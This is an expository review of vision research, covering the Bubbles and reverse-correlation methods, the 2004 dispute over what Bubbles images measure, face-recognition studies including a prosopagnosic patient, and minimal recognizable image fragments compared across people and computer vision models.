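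Pigeons can use the mouth to sort pictures of faces without understanding smiles. If most of the difference between two sets of pictures is around the mouth, any observer that learns to sort them will probably use it. To learn more from an agreement between two species, an experimenter needs a task in which the most obvious information and the information people prefer are in different places.

An experiment by Gibson, Lazareva and colleagues comes close to this. They taught people and pigeons to recognise four shapes, then used Bubbles to find which parts each species relied on. Both relied on the corners, where edges meet. A computer model of the task showed that other parts of these pictures were more informative, so the pictures alone don't explain why both species used corners. The researchers think they did so because corners are reliable in the world at large. Edges that meet on an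 object also meet in its image from almost any viewpoint, whereas unconnected edges rarely seem to meet by accident. The visual systems of birds and people are anatomically quite different, but apparently both are biased towards features that remain stable in this way.

### A patient, and people of varying skill

Some people lose the ability to recognise faces after a brain injury, a condition called prosopagnosia. Caldara, Schyns and colleagues (2005), in *Does Prosopagnosia Take the Eyes Out of Face Representations?*, tested a 54-year-old woman known as PS, who had suffered a head injury in 1991. Her case was unusually informative because her eyesight was nearly normal and she had no trouble recognising objects. She could also tell that a face was a face, and judge its gender and expression almost as well as other people, but she could not recognise whose face it was.

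With about three hours of practice, PS learned to name ten photographed people without a mistake. She and seven people without brain injuries then named the same faces through random holes, while the program adjusted the number of holes to keep everyone at 75% correct. PS needed 157 holes on average, and the others needed 38. PS also improved less with practice, although she did about twice as many trials. The number of holes she needed fell by 42% between her first three sessions and her last three, compared with 54% for the others. Even in her best session, she needed 116.

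PS also used different parts of the face from the other seven, who all used the eyes and, to a lesser extent, the mouth. She used the mouth and the outline of the face, and her map showed no significant use of the eyes. The fine detail she used was around the mouth, whereas the others used fine detail around the eyes. Caldara and colleagues note that people with normal vision similarly rely on the lower face and the outline when a face is unfamiliar.

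PS needed about four times as many holes as the others to reach the same accuracy. Her map therefore came from nearly complete faces, where other visible features can make up for a hidden one, so it is not quite comparable with a map made from scattered fragments. But the extra holes fell on the eyes as often as on the mouth, so they do not explain why she benefited from seeing the mouth and not the eyes. Her results show that a person can name faces correctly three times out of four without using the eyes, the region other people find most useful, though one patient cannot show that all prosopagnosia works this way.

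Royer, Blais and colleagues (2018) tested whether the same difference exists, in a milder form, among people without injuries. In *Greater Reliance on the Eye Region Predicts Better Face Recognition Ability*, they gave fifty people six tests of face and object processing, and used Bubbles to measure which parts of a face each person relied on. The group as a whole relied on the eyes, and people who were better with faces used the eye region more, especially the eye on the left of the picture. Use of this region accounted for about 20% of the variation in ability.

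That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. With fifty people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 42%. The correlation also doesn't show whether using the eyes makes people good at recognising faces, or whether people who are good at it learn to use the eyes. Still, its direction matches the case of PS, who had lost most of her ability and made little use of the eyes.

### Brain responses in place of answers

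The experimenter can also replace the right or wrong answer with a measurement of brain activity, and sort the masks by how strongly the brain responded. The first such studies used electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp with millisecond precision. A face produces a characteristic wave after about 170 milliseconds. Early activity towards the back and side of the head responds to the eye on the opposite side of the face, which Gosselin (2017) counts among the landmark findings in *Fifteen years of research in high-level vision with classification images*. The activity depends on what the task requires only later, according to the review of this work in *Classification images reveal the information sensitivity of brain voxels in fMRI* (Smith, Muckli and colleagues, 2008).

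EEG measures the timing of brain activity well but its location only roughly. Smith and colleagues therefore used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen separately in thousands of small blocks of the brain, called voxels. Two observers lay in the scanner and judged whether faces seen through random holes were happy, fearful or neutral. One completed 2,700 usable trials and the other 1,620. Smith and colleagues set the number of holes at 17 for happy faces, 29 for fearful ones and 34 for neutral ones, because other observers in a pilot study had been correct about 75% of the time with these numbers.

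The ordinary Bubbles images made from the observers' answers passed the cluster test for the mouth in happy faces and the eyes in fearful ones. For the brain, Smith and colleagues used each voxel's signal four seconds after the picture appeared, since blood oxygen changes slowly. They added up the masks from trials on which the signal was above that voxel's median and subtracted the masks from trials on which it was below. This gave them a picture for each voxel showing which parts of the face went with a stronger response. They compared each picture with the mouth and eye regions found from the observers' answers. To estimate how much resemblance would arise by chance, they shuffled the pairing of signals and masks 999 times and repeated the comparison each time.

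On happy trials, the brain areas that passed the test in the first observer all responded to the mouth and none to the eyes. They included the anterior cingulate, near the front of the brain, and an area of the right temporal lobe involved in perceiving faces. On fearful trials, the observer's accuracy depended on the eyes, but only one area, in the frontal lobe, responded to the eyes alone. Three others responded to the mouth, or to the mouth and eyes together, so a brain area can evidently respond to a feature that contributes little to the observer's answer.

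For the second observer, only two areas responded to the mouth on happy trials, and neither was among the first observer's. No area passed the threshold on fearful trials, perhaps because this observer had completed fewer of them. A second method of analysis, with more lenient thresholds, found three areas common to both observers. These results only modestly support the involvement of any particular brain area. The observers' answers agreed much better, and both relied on the mouth for happiness and the eyes for fear.

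## 2004: the dispute over what a Bubbles image measures

Bonnar and colleagues concluded that if the eyes stand out in a Bubbles image, people use the eyes when they see the whole face. They multiplied each face by its diagnostic regions and called the result the "effective stimulus", a picture of the information the visual system uses for the task. Murray and Gold disputed this interpretation. They showed mathematically that even for a linear observer, a Bubbles image omits part of what influences the answers. Their experiment also suggests that people may do the task differently when they see only fragments than when they see the whole picture.

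### The Bubbles image of a linear observer

In reverse correlation the experimenter adds noise to the picture, whereas a Bubbles mask multiplies it. To keep the algebra simple, suppose each hole uncovers a single point, so that the mask value $W_i$ is either 0 or 1. On a trial with signal X, the linear observer's total is

$$s = \sum_i (W_i I_i^X)\, T_i + Z = \sum_i W_i\, (T_i I_i^X) + Z.$$

Moving the brackets does not change the sum, but it turns the problem into a familiar one. The observer gives the same answers as someone who looks only at the mask and gives point $i$ a weight of $T_i I_i^X$. Since the mask is random, averaging it by answer recovers those weights, just as averaging added noise recovers a template. Over the X trials with a right answer, the average mask at point $i$ is approximately

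$$k_0 + k\, T_i I_i^X.$$

On Y trials the right answer is Y, which requires a low total, so the sign changes:

$$l_0 - k\, T_i I_i^Y.$$

The Bubbles formula pools the right answers from both kinds of trial. Adding the two expressions gives a constant plus a multiple of $T_i (I_i^X - I_i^Y)$. The formula then divides by the sum of all the masks. In the long run the holes fall evenly over the picture, so this division changes only the constants.

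The derivation assumes that no single point has much influence on the answer, that the observer answers X and Y equally often, and that the total varies equally for both signals. Without the last two conditions, the multiplier $k$ could differ between the X and Y trials, and the result would no longer depend only on the difference between the signals.

Real holes are wider than a point, which blurs the map twice. A hole uncovers a whole neighbourhood, so its effect on the answer depends on the average of $T_i I_i$ over that neighbourhood. The experimenter then adds up the holes themselves, not just their centres, and this spreads each effect over the width of a hole again. With $b$ for the shape of a hole, $*$ for blurring and $\circ$ for multiplication point by point, the expected Bubbles image is

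$$E[B] = u + v \cdot b * b * \big(T \circ (I^X - I^Y)\big).$$

The constants $u$ and $v$ depend on things like the observer's accuracy and internal noise, and they are the same everywhere in the picture.

Blurring twice with a Gaussian hole is the same as blurring once with a hole 1.41 times as wide, which matters for some of the face results. In the band from 5.62 to 11.25 cycles per face, Bonnar and colleagues found only a "holistic" map in which the features ran together. But the holes in that band were so wide that two blurs would turn even a single useful point into a spot whose width at half its peak was 63% of the picture's width, so the map would have looked holistic whatever people used. Murray and Gold suggest that the blur may also explain why Bubbles seems to need fewer trials than reverse correlation, since reverse correlation with smoothed noise might save as many trials.

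### A point that sways answers and leaves no trace

Ignoring the blur, suppose an image has three points, the observer's template is (1, 1, 0), and the difference between the signals is (1, 0, 1). The observer relies on the first two points, but the signals differ only at the first and third. The classification image is proportional to the template, (1, 1, 0). The Bubbles image is a constant plus a multiple of (1, 0, 0).

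The second point does not appear in the Bubbles image even though it strongly affects the answers. Suppose the points have values of ½, 1 and ½ in signal X, and −½, 1 and −½ in signal Y, measured from a grey background. The mask shows each point half the time, the internal noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the criterion is 0.5. Whenever the second point is visible, it adds 1 to the total and makes the observer more likely to answer X. This raises accuracy from 40% to 77% on X trials and lowers it from 77% to 40% on Y trials. Averaged over both kinds of trial, accuracy is 59% whether the second point is visible or hidden.

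Accuracy is also 59% whether the third point is visible or hidden, because the observer ignores that point. So the Bubbles image cannot distinguish a place that influences the answers without improving accuracy from a place that has no influence. Only the first point's visibility changes accuracy, which is 67% when the point is visible and 50% when it is hidden.

Some of the missing information can still be recovered from the data. If the experimenter sorted the masks by answer, separately for X trials and Y trials, the second point would show up clearly as a bias towards answering X. But no way of sorting the masks can recover a place that is blank in both signals, such as the gap between the discs of an illusory square, because a hole over blank grey looks the same as the grey mask around it.

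Murray and Gold conclude that reverse correlation is the better method for a linear observer. Because the experimenter knows the signals and the shape of the holes, they can calculate the expected Bubbles image from a classification image. They cannot calculate the classification image from a Bubbles image wherever the signals are identical.

### Represented, available and potent information

Gosselin and Schyns had already observed that the two methods recover different things, and considered them complementary. They used "represented information" for what a classification image shows, "available information" for what an ideal observer would use, and "potent information" for what a Bubbles image shows. They proposed that potent information is the overlap of the other two.

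| Kind of information | What it consists of | How to measure it | In the three-point example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represented | what influences the observer's answers | classification image | first and second points |
| Available | what distinguishes the signals | template of the ideal observer | first and third points |
| Potent | what helps the observer answer correctly | Bubbles image | first point |

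For a linear observer, the formula confirms this proposal and shows that the overlap is, apart from the blur, the product of the two templates. For other observers the proposal can fail, and Murray and Gold give the vernier task as a likely case. Suppose one line is always in the same place, and the observer judges whether a second line lies to its left or right. The fixed line is identical in both signals, so it contains no available information. Yet hiding it would make the position of the second line harder to judge, so a Bubbles image would probably show it, correctly, as useful. The proposal would fail here because it leaves out information that is useful only in combination with something else.

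Researchers still use these terms, sometimes outside the conditions that gave them a clear meaning. *The dual nature of the human face* applies Bubbles to judgements of how trustworthy or dominant a face looks, and defines potent information as the interaction of what the observer represents and what the picture physically contains. There is no right answer to whether a computer-generated face is trustworthy, so no ideal observer can define what information is available.

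### What people do with fragments

Earlier work suggested that covering part of a stimulus changes what people use. Murray and Gold cite an experiment by Schwartz, Bayer and Pelli in which the regions people used to identify faces depended on which regions noise covered. They also note that people can read a letter from whichever narrow band of spatial frequencies is shown, but use just one narrow band when the whole letter is visible. A map made from partial stimuli could therefore show more bands than people normally use.

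For their own test, Murray and Gold used the illusory squares that Gold and colleagues had studied with noise in 2000. They included both the illusory version and a fragmented version, in which the discs do not suggest a square. Three undergraduates who did not know the purpose of the experiment did the fat-or-thin task in two or three sessions of 1,200 to 1,500 trials, divided between the two versions. Each picture lasted 200 milliseconds, and a sound indicated whether the answer was right. A staircase procedure adjusted the number of holes to keep accuracy at about 71%, which took 30 holes on average.

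The holes had a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, while each disc was a degree across. If the holes fell evenly over the square that just encloses the discs, only about a seventh of the square was visible at half contrast or more. On roughly four trials in ten, no part of a given disc's cut edges was visible at that contrast or more. An observer who always used the same disc would often have had to guess.

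In the fragmented version, the Bubbles images of all three observers peaked at two or three discs. With added noise, Gold and colleagues had found that each of their three observers used a single disc, and Murray had since found the same in five more people. If the method made no difference, the chance that the three people out of eleven who used several discs would all be in the Bubbles experiment is 1 in 165. The contrast is hard to dismiss, although the groups consisted of different people who were not randomly assigned.

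In the illusory version, one of the three observers relied on a single disc. With added noise, every observer had used one or two whole sides of the square. Murray and Gold think that scattered fragments do not produce a strong impression of a square and so give people less reason to treat its sides as units.

These maps might have differed only because the two methods measure different things. To rule this out, Murray and Gold used their formula to calculate, from the earlier classification images, the Bubbles images that the same strategies should produce. For the fragmented version, the predicted image showed only the edges of the top-left disc. The actual maps included other discs, so if the linear model describes the observers fairly well, they must have used a different strategy.

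The new discs were also white instead of black, larger, and rotated by 10 degrees instead of 1.75. These changes probably don't explain the result, because Murray had found the original pattern with white discs of the new size rotated by up to 8 degrees. The Bubbles displays were shorter than the half-second displays used in 2000, but it isn't obvious why less time would lead people to use more discs.

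The result makes sense if any one of the four discs gives the answer. A person who sees all four can then choose one and ignore the rest, but someone who sees a random selection does better by using whatever appears. In that case the Bubbles image correctly shows every disc from which people can get the answer, but not which discs they use in ordinary viewing.

### Does added noise change what people do as well?

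The comparison assumes that people use the same strategy on a picture with added noise as on a clear one. Allard, Faubert and Pelli (2016), in *Using Noise to Characterize Vision*, treat this as something researchers usually assume. Murray and Gold give three reasons to believe it. One is that added noise leaves the whole picture on the screen, so people don't need to fall back on features they would otherwise ignore. Another is that the visual system already has to cope with its own internal noise, so a noisy picture is not a wholly new kind of problem.

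The reason they find most convincing comes from measurements of contrast energy, the squared contrast added up over the picture. Experiments on many tasks, including the fat and thin squares, have found that the energy people need to do the task rises in an approximately straight line as the noise gets stronger. The slope depends on how efficient the template is, so the line would bend if people switched to a better or worse template at some level of noise.

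The straight line shows that efficiency stays constant, but not quite that people keep using the same places. People could switch between two equally efficient templates and the line would still be straight, although it would be a coincidence if this happened in task after task.

### The control experiment of 2001

To check that the holes had not changed people's strategy, Gosselin and Schyns tested how well people identified whole faces, faces showing only the diagnostic regions from the main experiment, and faces showing only the regions that had not helped. At every display time they tested, people did about as well with the diagnostic regions as with whole faces, and much worse with the remaining regions. Gosselin and Schyns concluded that the diagnostic regions were the ones people use in whole faces.

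Murray and Gold first object that the experiment gave all three kinds of picture the same total contrast energy. A cut-down face therefore had as much energy in a few regions as a whole face has over its full area. If the diagnostic regions normally hold a quarter of the energy, equalising the totals quadruples their energy and doubles their contrast. People did slightly better with the diagnostic regions than with whole faces, and Gosselin and Schyns themselves said the extra contrast was probably the reason. At normal contrast, people might have done worse with the diagnostic regions than with whole faces, perhaps much worse.

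Even with matched contrast, equal accuracy on the whole face and the cut-down face would not show that people normally use every feature in the Bubbles image, because some features may be redundant. Suppose someone identifies a whole face by the eyes alone but can use the mouth when the eyes are hidden. The holes sometimes reveal only the mouth, so the Bubbles image includes both the eyes and the mouth. The cut-down face then shows both, and the person identifies it by the eyes, as accurately as a whole face and without using the mouth in either case. Someone who always combines the eyes and mouth could get the same scores.

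Murray and Gold mention two other ways the scores could match by accident. People may use a wider area of a whole face but combine its parts less efficiently, or they may gain from the extra parts but lose as much because neighbouring parts interfere with one another. The control does establish that the diagnostic regions are sufficient for good performance, at least at raised contrast, and that the other regions are much less useful on their own. It was not designed to show whether people use all of the diagnostic regions when nothing is hidden.

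### The reply and the rejoinder

Gosselin and Schyns replied in the same volume of *Vision Research* with *No troubles with bubbles*. Murray and Gold (2004) summarized and answered its main arguments in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns*.

By this account, Gosselin and Schyns argued that the linear model is too narrow to set standards for research on how people categorise what they see. They added that Bubbles can sample more than locations in a picture, including separate bands of spatial frequency. Murray and Gold answered that their proof applies to any description of the stimulus, however abstract, as long as the observer's decision is a weighted sum of the values in that description plus Gaussian noise. They also pointed out that many nonlinear observers behave almost linearly when the stimuli vary only a little.

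That last defence works better for reverse correlation with weak noise than for Bubbles, where large parts of the picture appear and disappear from trial to trial. Gosselin and Schyns were right that nobody had shown that face naming is linear, but rejecting the linear model does not make a Bubbles image easier to interpret. For any observer, the image shows accuracy when a place was visible, averaged over random views of everything else. Inferring what the person does with a complete face takes further assumptions.

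Second, Gosselin and Schyns argued in their reply that a Bubbles image can reveal the whole template. Single-pixel holes remove the blur, so dividing the map by the difference between the signals should leave the template, except where the difference is zero. They regarded those exceptions as unimportant.

Murray and Gold thought the blur could be dealt with, though nobody had run an experiment with single-pixel holes. They were mainly concerned about the zeros, because people often respond to places or moments that contain no information. Their examples include fixed landmarks in vernier tasks, the illusory edges of the squares, locations people have been cued to ignore, and the time just before or after a faint signal. People also tend to give weight to the area around an informative place, probably because they are unsure exactly where the signal is.

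Dividing also works badly where the signals differ only slightly. Suppose an observer gives two points a weight of 1 each, and the signals differ by 1 at the first point and by 0.05 at the second. If the first point is 0.10 above the background of the Bubbles image, the second is only 0.005 above it. With a chance error of 0.01 at both points, dividing gives a weight of 1 plus or minus 0.1 at the first and 1 plus or minus 2 at the second. The second estimate is useless, and making it as precise as the first would take about 400 times as many trials. Murray and Gold therefore have a much stronger case.

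The third argument concerned strategy. Gosselin and Schyns reported a new face identification task in which Bubbles and reverse correlation gave roughly similar results. Murray and Gold objected that Gosselin and Schyns had pooled the faces when they calculated the classification image. In a task with many faces and two possible answers, a linear observer would normally have a separate template for each face, so the analysis has to sort the noise by face as well as by answer.

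They also objected that one task in which holes do not change people's strategy cannot show that holes never do, and that the holes apparently did change it in the experiment with squares. The reply did not discuss what that experiment implied about strategy. But by the same reasoning, a result about four redundant discs does not show that people change how they recognise faces. Experimenters are therefore left to check in each new task whether the holes change people's strategy, and the risk is greatest when a stimulus contains several features that would each be enough to do the task.

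Gosselin and Schyns also noted that people often see partly hidden objects, so looking through holes is less artificial than it seems. Murray and Gold replied that one object usually hides a single large part of another, and that people do not normally identify a face through 25 small holes.

### Smaller holes or weaker noise

One experiment in Gosselin and Schyns's reply narrowed the disagreement. They measured how much contrast people needed to identify a face as the number of holes changed. The contrast energy needed in the full picture fell in a straight line as holes were added, which they took as a sign that people's strategy stayed constant. Murray and Gold found this plausible but wanted a proof, because no one had worked out what such a line should look like for an observer who is unsure where the holes will be.

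But the experiment used 400 to 700 very small holes, while earlier ones had typically used about 25 medium-sized holes. With hundreds of tiny holes, almost every feature is partly visible on every trial, so people have little reason to switch between features. If the holes were microscopic and countless, adding more would only raise the contrast. Murray and Gold therefore thought the experiment gave little support to Bubbles as researchers had used it, but they welcomed the smaller holes as an improvement.

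Murray and Gold had proposed something similar themselves. The derivation requires only that the mask multiplies the picture, so the mask need not consist of holes. They suggested multiplying the contrast of every pixel by a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. On most trials a given pixel would then have between 80% and 120% of its normal contrast, and the whole picture would stay visible. For a linear observer, the resulting map would contain the same information as an ordinary Bubbles image. They were still testing the idea when they published it.

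The proposed weak noise would need at least 25 times as many trials to reveal the same detail as a mask that shows each point half the time. Such a mask varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, five times that of the noise. With the noise, each point's effect on accuracy would be a fifth as large, and the number of trials needed grows with the square of that reduction. Tiny holes are a compromise, because they vary the picture strongly at each point while leaving part of every feature visible.

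### Later tests with faces

Royer, Blais and colleagues (2015), in *When less is more*, tested the concern that hiding most of a face makes people process it unnaturally. Many psychologists believe that people perceive a face as a whole, which would make isolated patches especially disruptive. The researchers measured how well people processed whole faces, and how many holes in a mask each person needed to recognise the face behind it. People who were better with whole faces needed fewer holes, with a correlation of −0.79, or −0.72 after controlling for general visual and cognitive ability.

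A correlation of −0.79 means that skill with whole faces accounts for about 62% of the variation in the number of holes. Such a strong link would be surprising if the masked task depended on an unrelated skill, such as solving puzzles from fragments. Côté, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024), in *An online replication of the association between face processing abilities*, found the association again in 115 people, who matched a face to one of two others seen through small holes.

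Royer and colleagues concluded that face processing is quite insensitive to how much of the face is missing. Their correlation supports the narrower claim that people who are good with whole faces are also good with partial ones. If everyone used only the eyes in a whole face and switched to the mouth whenever the eyes were hidden, skilled people could still need fewer holes than unskilled ones. The ranking of people would stay the same, but the Bubbles images would overstate how much they use the mouth in a whole face.

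Bonnar and colleagues point out that people identifying whole faces look mostly at the eyes and mouth, the two regions that stand out most in the researchers' own map for identity. The holes are therefore unlikely to have created the interest in those regions. But people can look at a feature without using it, and can use one they are not looking at directly, so gaze recordings cannot show how much each region contributes when the whole face is visible.

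## 2016: the smallest image fragments people can recognise

Bubbles and reverse correlation require observers to respond hundreds or thousands of times to a few familiar pictures. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, instead measured how little of an unfamiliar photograph people need to recognise the object in it. They cut pictures down step by step until viewers could no longer name the object, then tested computer models on the last fragments people had recognised.

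### The search

Ullman and colleagues started with ten greyscale pictures: a plane, a ship, a fly, an eagle, a horse, a bicycle, a car, an eye, a pair of glasses and a man in a suit. Even the full pictures were coarse, with 50 by 50 samples (independent grey values) each. Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman later built a model of the results, and their paper *Full interpretation of minimal images* (2017) describes how the search for the smallest recognisable fragments worked.

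Thirty people looked at a picture for as long as they liked and tried to name the object. If at least half were right, the experimenters made five versions of the picture, each reduced by 20%. Four were crops, each cut at a different corner, and the fifth showed the whole view at a lower resolution. New viewers then tried to name the object in each version, and the search continued from every version that at least half of them recognised. The search stopped at any picture that passed this test but whose five reduced versions all failed it. Such a picture is called a minimal image, or minimal recognizable configuration (MIRC). Changing the 50% cutoff made little difference to the results.

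Minimal images averaged about 15 samples across. If each reduction cuts the number of samples along a side by a fifth, going from 50 to 15 takes five or six reductions.

Ullman explained in the lecture *Atoms of Recognition* that the experiment needed so many people because someone who has recognised a fragment will also recognise a smaller version of it from memory. Each viewer could therefore see only one version of each picture. Ben-Yosef and colleagues reported more than 15,000 participants, most of them recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. With 30 viewers per fragment, even 14,000 people could judge no more than about 470 fragments of each picture.

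Memory has a large effect on recognition. Casile, Cordier and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of minimal recognizable configurations in the human brain*, showed 12 epilepsy patients the unrecognisable reduced versions first, then the minimal images, then the full pictures, and finally the reduced versions again. On the second showing, recognition of the reduced versions rose by 78 percentage points, almost to the level of the minimal images, so they must still contain enough information for someone who knows the picture. The patients may simply have matched a blurred patch to a photograph they remembered, which a viewer who had not seen the photograph could not do.

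### A steep drop

In one pair, 28 of 30 viewers (93%) recognised the minimal image and one of 30 (3%) recognised a reduced version of it. The average drop between a minimal image and a reduced version, called the recognition gap, was 71 percentage points. If recognition had fallen evenly from 100% to zero over six reductions, each reduction would have lowered it by about 17 points.

The stopping rule does not guarantee such a steep drop in recognition. A fragment that 52% of viewers recognise would count as minimal even if 48% recognised each of its reduced versions. Ullman and colleagues slightly understate the change in the image when they call it minute, because a crop that takes a fifth off both the width and the height removes 36% of the area.

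With 30 viewers, a measured rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, so chance partly determined which fragments counted as minimal. Choosing fragments at such a boundary also tends to slightly exaggerate the gap in recognition between a minimal image and its reduced version. Gruber, Ullman and Ahissar (2021), in *Oculo-retinal dynamics can explain the perception of minimal recognizable configurations*, tested ten of these pairs on 20 new people, who saw each picture for three seconds. On first viewing, people recognised 80% of the minimal images and 24% of the reduced versions. The researchers had picked reduced versions for which recognition fell by at least half in the original search, so the result confirms that steep drops are repeatable but doesn't show how common they are.

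Ben-Yosef and colleagues compared the two images in each pair to see what the reduction had removed. In one picture of a man in a suit, the reduced image lacked the left edge of the tie, and recognition fell from 64% to 3%. In pictures of a horse's head, two lines around the muzzle no longer met. A ship became unrecognisable when cropping removed the characteristic texture of the water.

Each object contained many minimal images, which overlapped and came in different sizes. Some showed a small part in detail, and others showed a larger view at low resolution. People are therefore like the observer in the four-region example who needs either A or B. This redundancy explains how people can recognise a horse partly hidden by a tree, yet fail to recognise a fragment whose edge has been trimmed.

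Most viewers can recognise an object from a minimal image alone, but they may not need that fragment, or use it when they see the whole object. The image is also minimal only with respect to the five reductions that the experimenters tried. Deleting a patch from the middle, for example, might have left some minimal images recognisable. Ben-Yosef and colleagues suspect that people can recognise an object only if at least one of its minimal images is intact, but they leave the question open, since two damaged fragments might be enough together.

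### What the models did with the same fragments

Ullman and colleagues then tested models on the fragments that people had selected. The models, all trained on labelled images, included HMAX, which imitates the early stages of human object recognition, and deep networks published in 2012 and 2015. Funke and colleagues report that the models' average recognition gap was 0.14, with a spread of 0.24. Even networks trained on minimal images recognised them much less accurately than people did.

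A model gives each fragment a score, so the experimenter has to decide which scores count as recognition. Ben-Yosef and colleagues set the threshold so that the model accepted the same share of minimal images as people recognised, then counted how many reduced versions also passed. A small gap between the acceptance rates for minimal images and reduced versions means that the model accepted many fragments in which people could no longer see the object.

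Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features and processes that the models lacked, and that these are critical for recognition. However, they measured both accuracy and the recognition gap on fragments selected using human answers. A network might also lose recognition abruptly, but one reduction earlier or later than people do. It would then recognise both fragments in a human pair or neither, and its gap would be zero. The accuracy comparison has a similar weakness, because the search kept only fragments that people could recognise, which excluded any that only a network could. Later researchers used networks to select the fragments and measured the gap again.

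The 2016 result is more secure as a claim about particular images. When a detail was lost and most people stopped recognising a horse or a tie, the responses of the models of the time often changed little. People and models were therefore sensitive to different things in those images, whether or not the models had steep drops in recognition elsewhere.

### Naming the parts of a fragment

Ben-Yosef and colleagues based one proposal for what the models lacked on what people saw inside minimal images. They marked a point or a line in a fragment and asked 30 people to name both it and the whole object. On average, people agreed on eight parts per fragment. In the horse's head, which was only a few samples high, they could identify the ear, eye, mouth, mane and neck.

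People who recognised the object could also name its parts. That alone doesn't show that they need the parts to recognise the object, because anyone who knows that a smudge is a horse's head can work out which corner must be the ear. Ben-Yosef and colleagues think that recognising the object helps people find its parts, and that finding the parts also helps them recognise the object. In their model, a quick first pass produces a candidate object, and a slower stage then checks for the parts that object should have and rejects the candidate if they don't fit.

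The slower stage starts with a proposed category, such as "horse's head". It searches for points, lines and patches that could be the expected parts, and tries many ways of matching them to those parts. For each match, it checks relations between the parts, such as whether two lines are parallel, one line ends inside a patch, or a small break separates two lines that should join. A set of decision trees then scores each match, and the best score becomes the model's confidence that the object is there. The number of combinations stays manageable because there are only about eight parts.

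The researchers compared this model with a 19-layer network on 12 new minimal images and 20 reduced versions for each of two categories.

| Recognition gap | Horse's head | Man in a suit |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Model with parts and relations | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 19-layer network | 0.20 | 0.37 |

By these figures, the network accepted about 11 of the 20 reduced versions of the man in a suit, and the parts model accepted about three. But the parts model had more help. People had marked every part in its 120 training examples, and the researchers had chosen its relations partly by studying what distinguishes minimal images from their reduced versions. The network had similar example images but no such guidance. The comparison shows that, for two categories, information about parts and relations is enough to produce a gap between minimal images and their reduced versions as large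 as the one in people, but it leaves open whether a network could learn the same information from better training.

A separate test reduces that worry a little. Ben-Yosef and colleagues trained another network to locate the parts, and it did about as well as a simpler version of their model that used only each part's appearance and usual location. For the horse's head, the parts found by the simpler version had an average overlap of 0.40 with the parts people marked, where 1 is a perfect match. The full version's overlap was 0.61, and the overlap between two people's markings was 0.75.

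The relations also helped distinguish true horse's heads from false alarms. The 19-layer network scored 1,943 of 200,000 pieces of other pictures at least as highly as its lowest-scoring true head. Adding the parts model as a second stage raised average precision, which measures how well the true heads rank above the false ones, from 0.78 to 0.87.

The best evidence that people depend on these relations comes from experiments that altered them. Ben-Yosef and colleagues redrew minimal images as sketches, confirmed that people still recognised them, and then changed one relation at a time. Smoothing the sharp bend at the knot of a tie lowered recognition by 41 points on average over five pairs. In other fragments, they removed a dark or bright spot by recolouring at most four pixels to match their neighbours. Recognition fell from 67% to 32% in one example and from 58% to 19% in another.

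The sketches are stronger evidence than the recoloured pixels. People recognised an intact sketch even though it differs from the photograph in almost every pixel, so they can tolerate a lot of change that preserves the relations. The recoloured fragments were compared only with the untouched fragment. A minimal image is by definition close to unrecognisable, so changing four other pixels might also have reduced recognition.

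### Recognition that takes seconds

The two-stage model predicts that people will be slow to recognise minimal images. *What Takes the Brain so Long* (Benoni, Harari and Ullman, 2020) tested this with 445 students. Each student saw ten pictures for a fixed time and had unlimited time to answer. In some conditions, a scrambled version of the picture followed immediately for 50 milliseconds. Unlike a mask that covers parts of an image, this kind limits how long the visual system can keep processing a picture after it disappears.

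| Viewing time | Minimal images, then scrambled picture | Minimal images alone | Whole objects, then scrambled picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 0% | | 73% |
| 100 ms | 3% | | |
| 200 ms | 18% | 45% | 99% |
| 500 ms | 45% | 48% | |
| 1 second | 50% | 59% | |
| 2 seconds | 60% | 59% | |
| No limit | | 69% | |

Students needed unlimited time to recognise minimal images about as well as they recognised whole objects in 50 milliseconds. They did as well after 200 milliseconds of viewing with no scrambled picture afterwards as after 500 milliseconds with one, so the trace an image leaves seems to add the equivalent of roughly 300 milliseconds of viewing. Students were also slow to recognise slightly larger fragments, one step before the minimal images in the search. They recognised 34% of these after 200 milliseconds of viewing followed by a scrambled picture, and 93% without a time limit.

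The averages combine very different results for the ten fragments. Recognition of the car rose from 31% to 86% between 200 and 500 milliseconds. Nobody recognised the horse at 200 milliseconds with the scrambled picture, and only 51% did with unlimited time. Each category had just one fragment, so the exact time course could differ for another set, but recognition was clearly slow.

Extra viewing time hardly helps people recognise ordinary pictures of objects. For the object pictures in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), people who saw an image for 100 milliseconds did 92% as well as people who saw it for two seconds. In the experiment with fragments, the score at 200 milliseconds was less than a third of the score at two seconds.

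Benoni and colleagues consider several reasons for the delay, including that people gather evidence gradually until they have enough to decide, as they do when judging which way a cloud of flickering dots is moving. The researchers doubt this explanation because a fragment does not change while people look at it, and because viewers choose among thousands of possible objects instead of two directions. The first objection isn't decisive, because the observer's internal noise varies from moment to moment, so continuing to look at a still picture can provide new evidence. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) lists gradual accumulation among the possible reasons why people need longer to recognise an object at an odd angle, and notes that coarse and fine detail may reach the cortex at different times.

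Benoni and colleagues favour the parts model's explanation, that the brain repeatedly compares the fragment with what it knows about a candidate object. Later recordings from inside the brain fit this idea. Casile and colleagues had access to 1,752 electrodes that doctors had implanted in the 12 patients to locate their seizures. The temporal lobe, which is heavily involved in recognising objects, began to respond differently to minimal images and their unrecognisable versions after a median of 343 milliseconds. In earlier studies, researchers could identify whole objects from brain activity after 100 to 200 milliseconds.

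In the six patients with enough electrodes for the analysis, Casile and colleagues estimated the direction in which signals travelled. When a patient viewed a minimal image, influence from the frontal lobe on the temporal lobe was stronger at first, beginning at a median of 96 milliseconds. Influence in the opposite direction became stronger later, at a median of 312 milliseconds. For unrecognisable versions, the researchers found only influence from the temporal lobe on the frontal lobe. The method infers direction by testing whether activity in one place helps predict later activity in another, so an unrecorded area that drives both could produce a false result. Even so, the early signals from the frontal lobe are hard to explain if the brain processes a fragment in only one direction.

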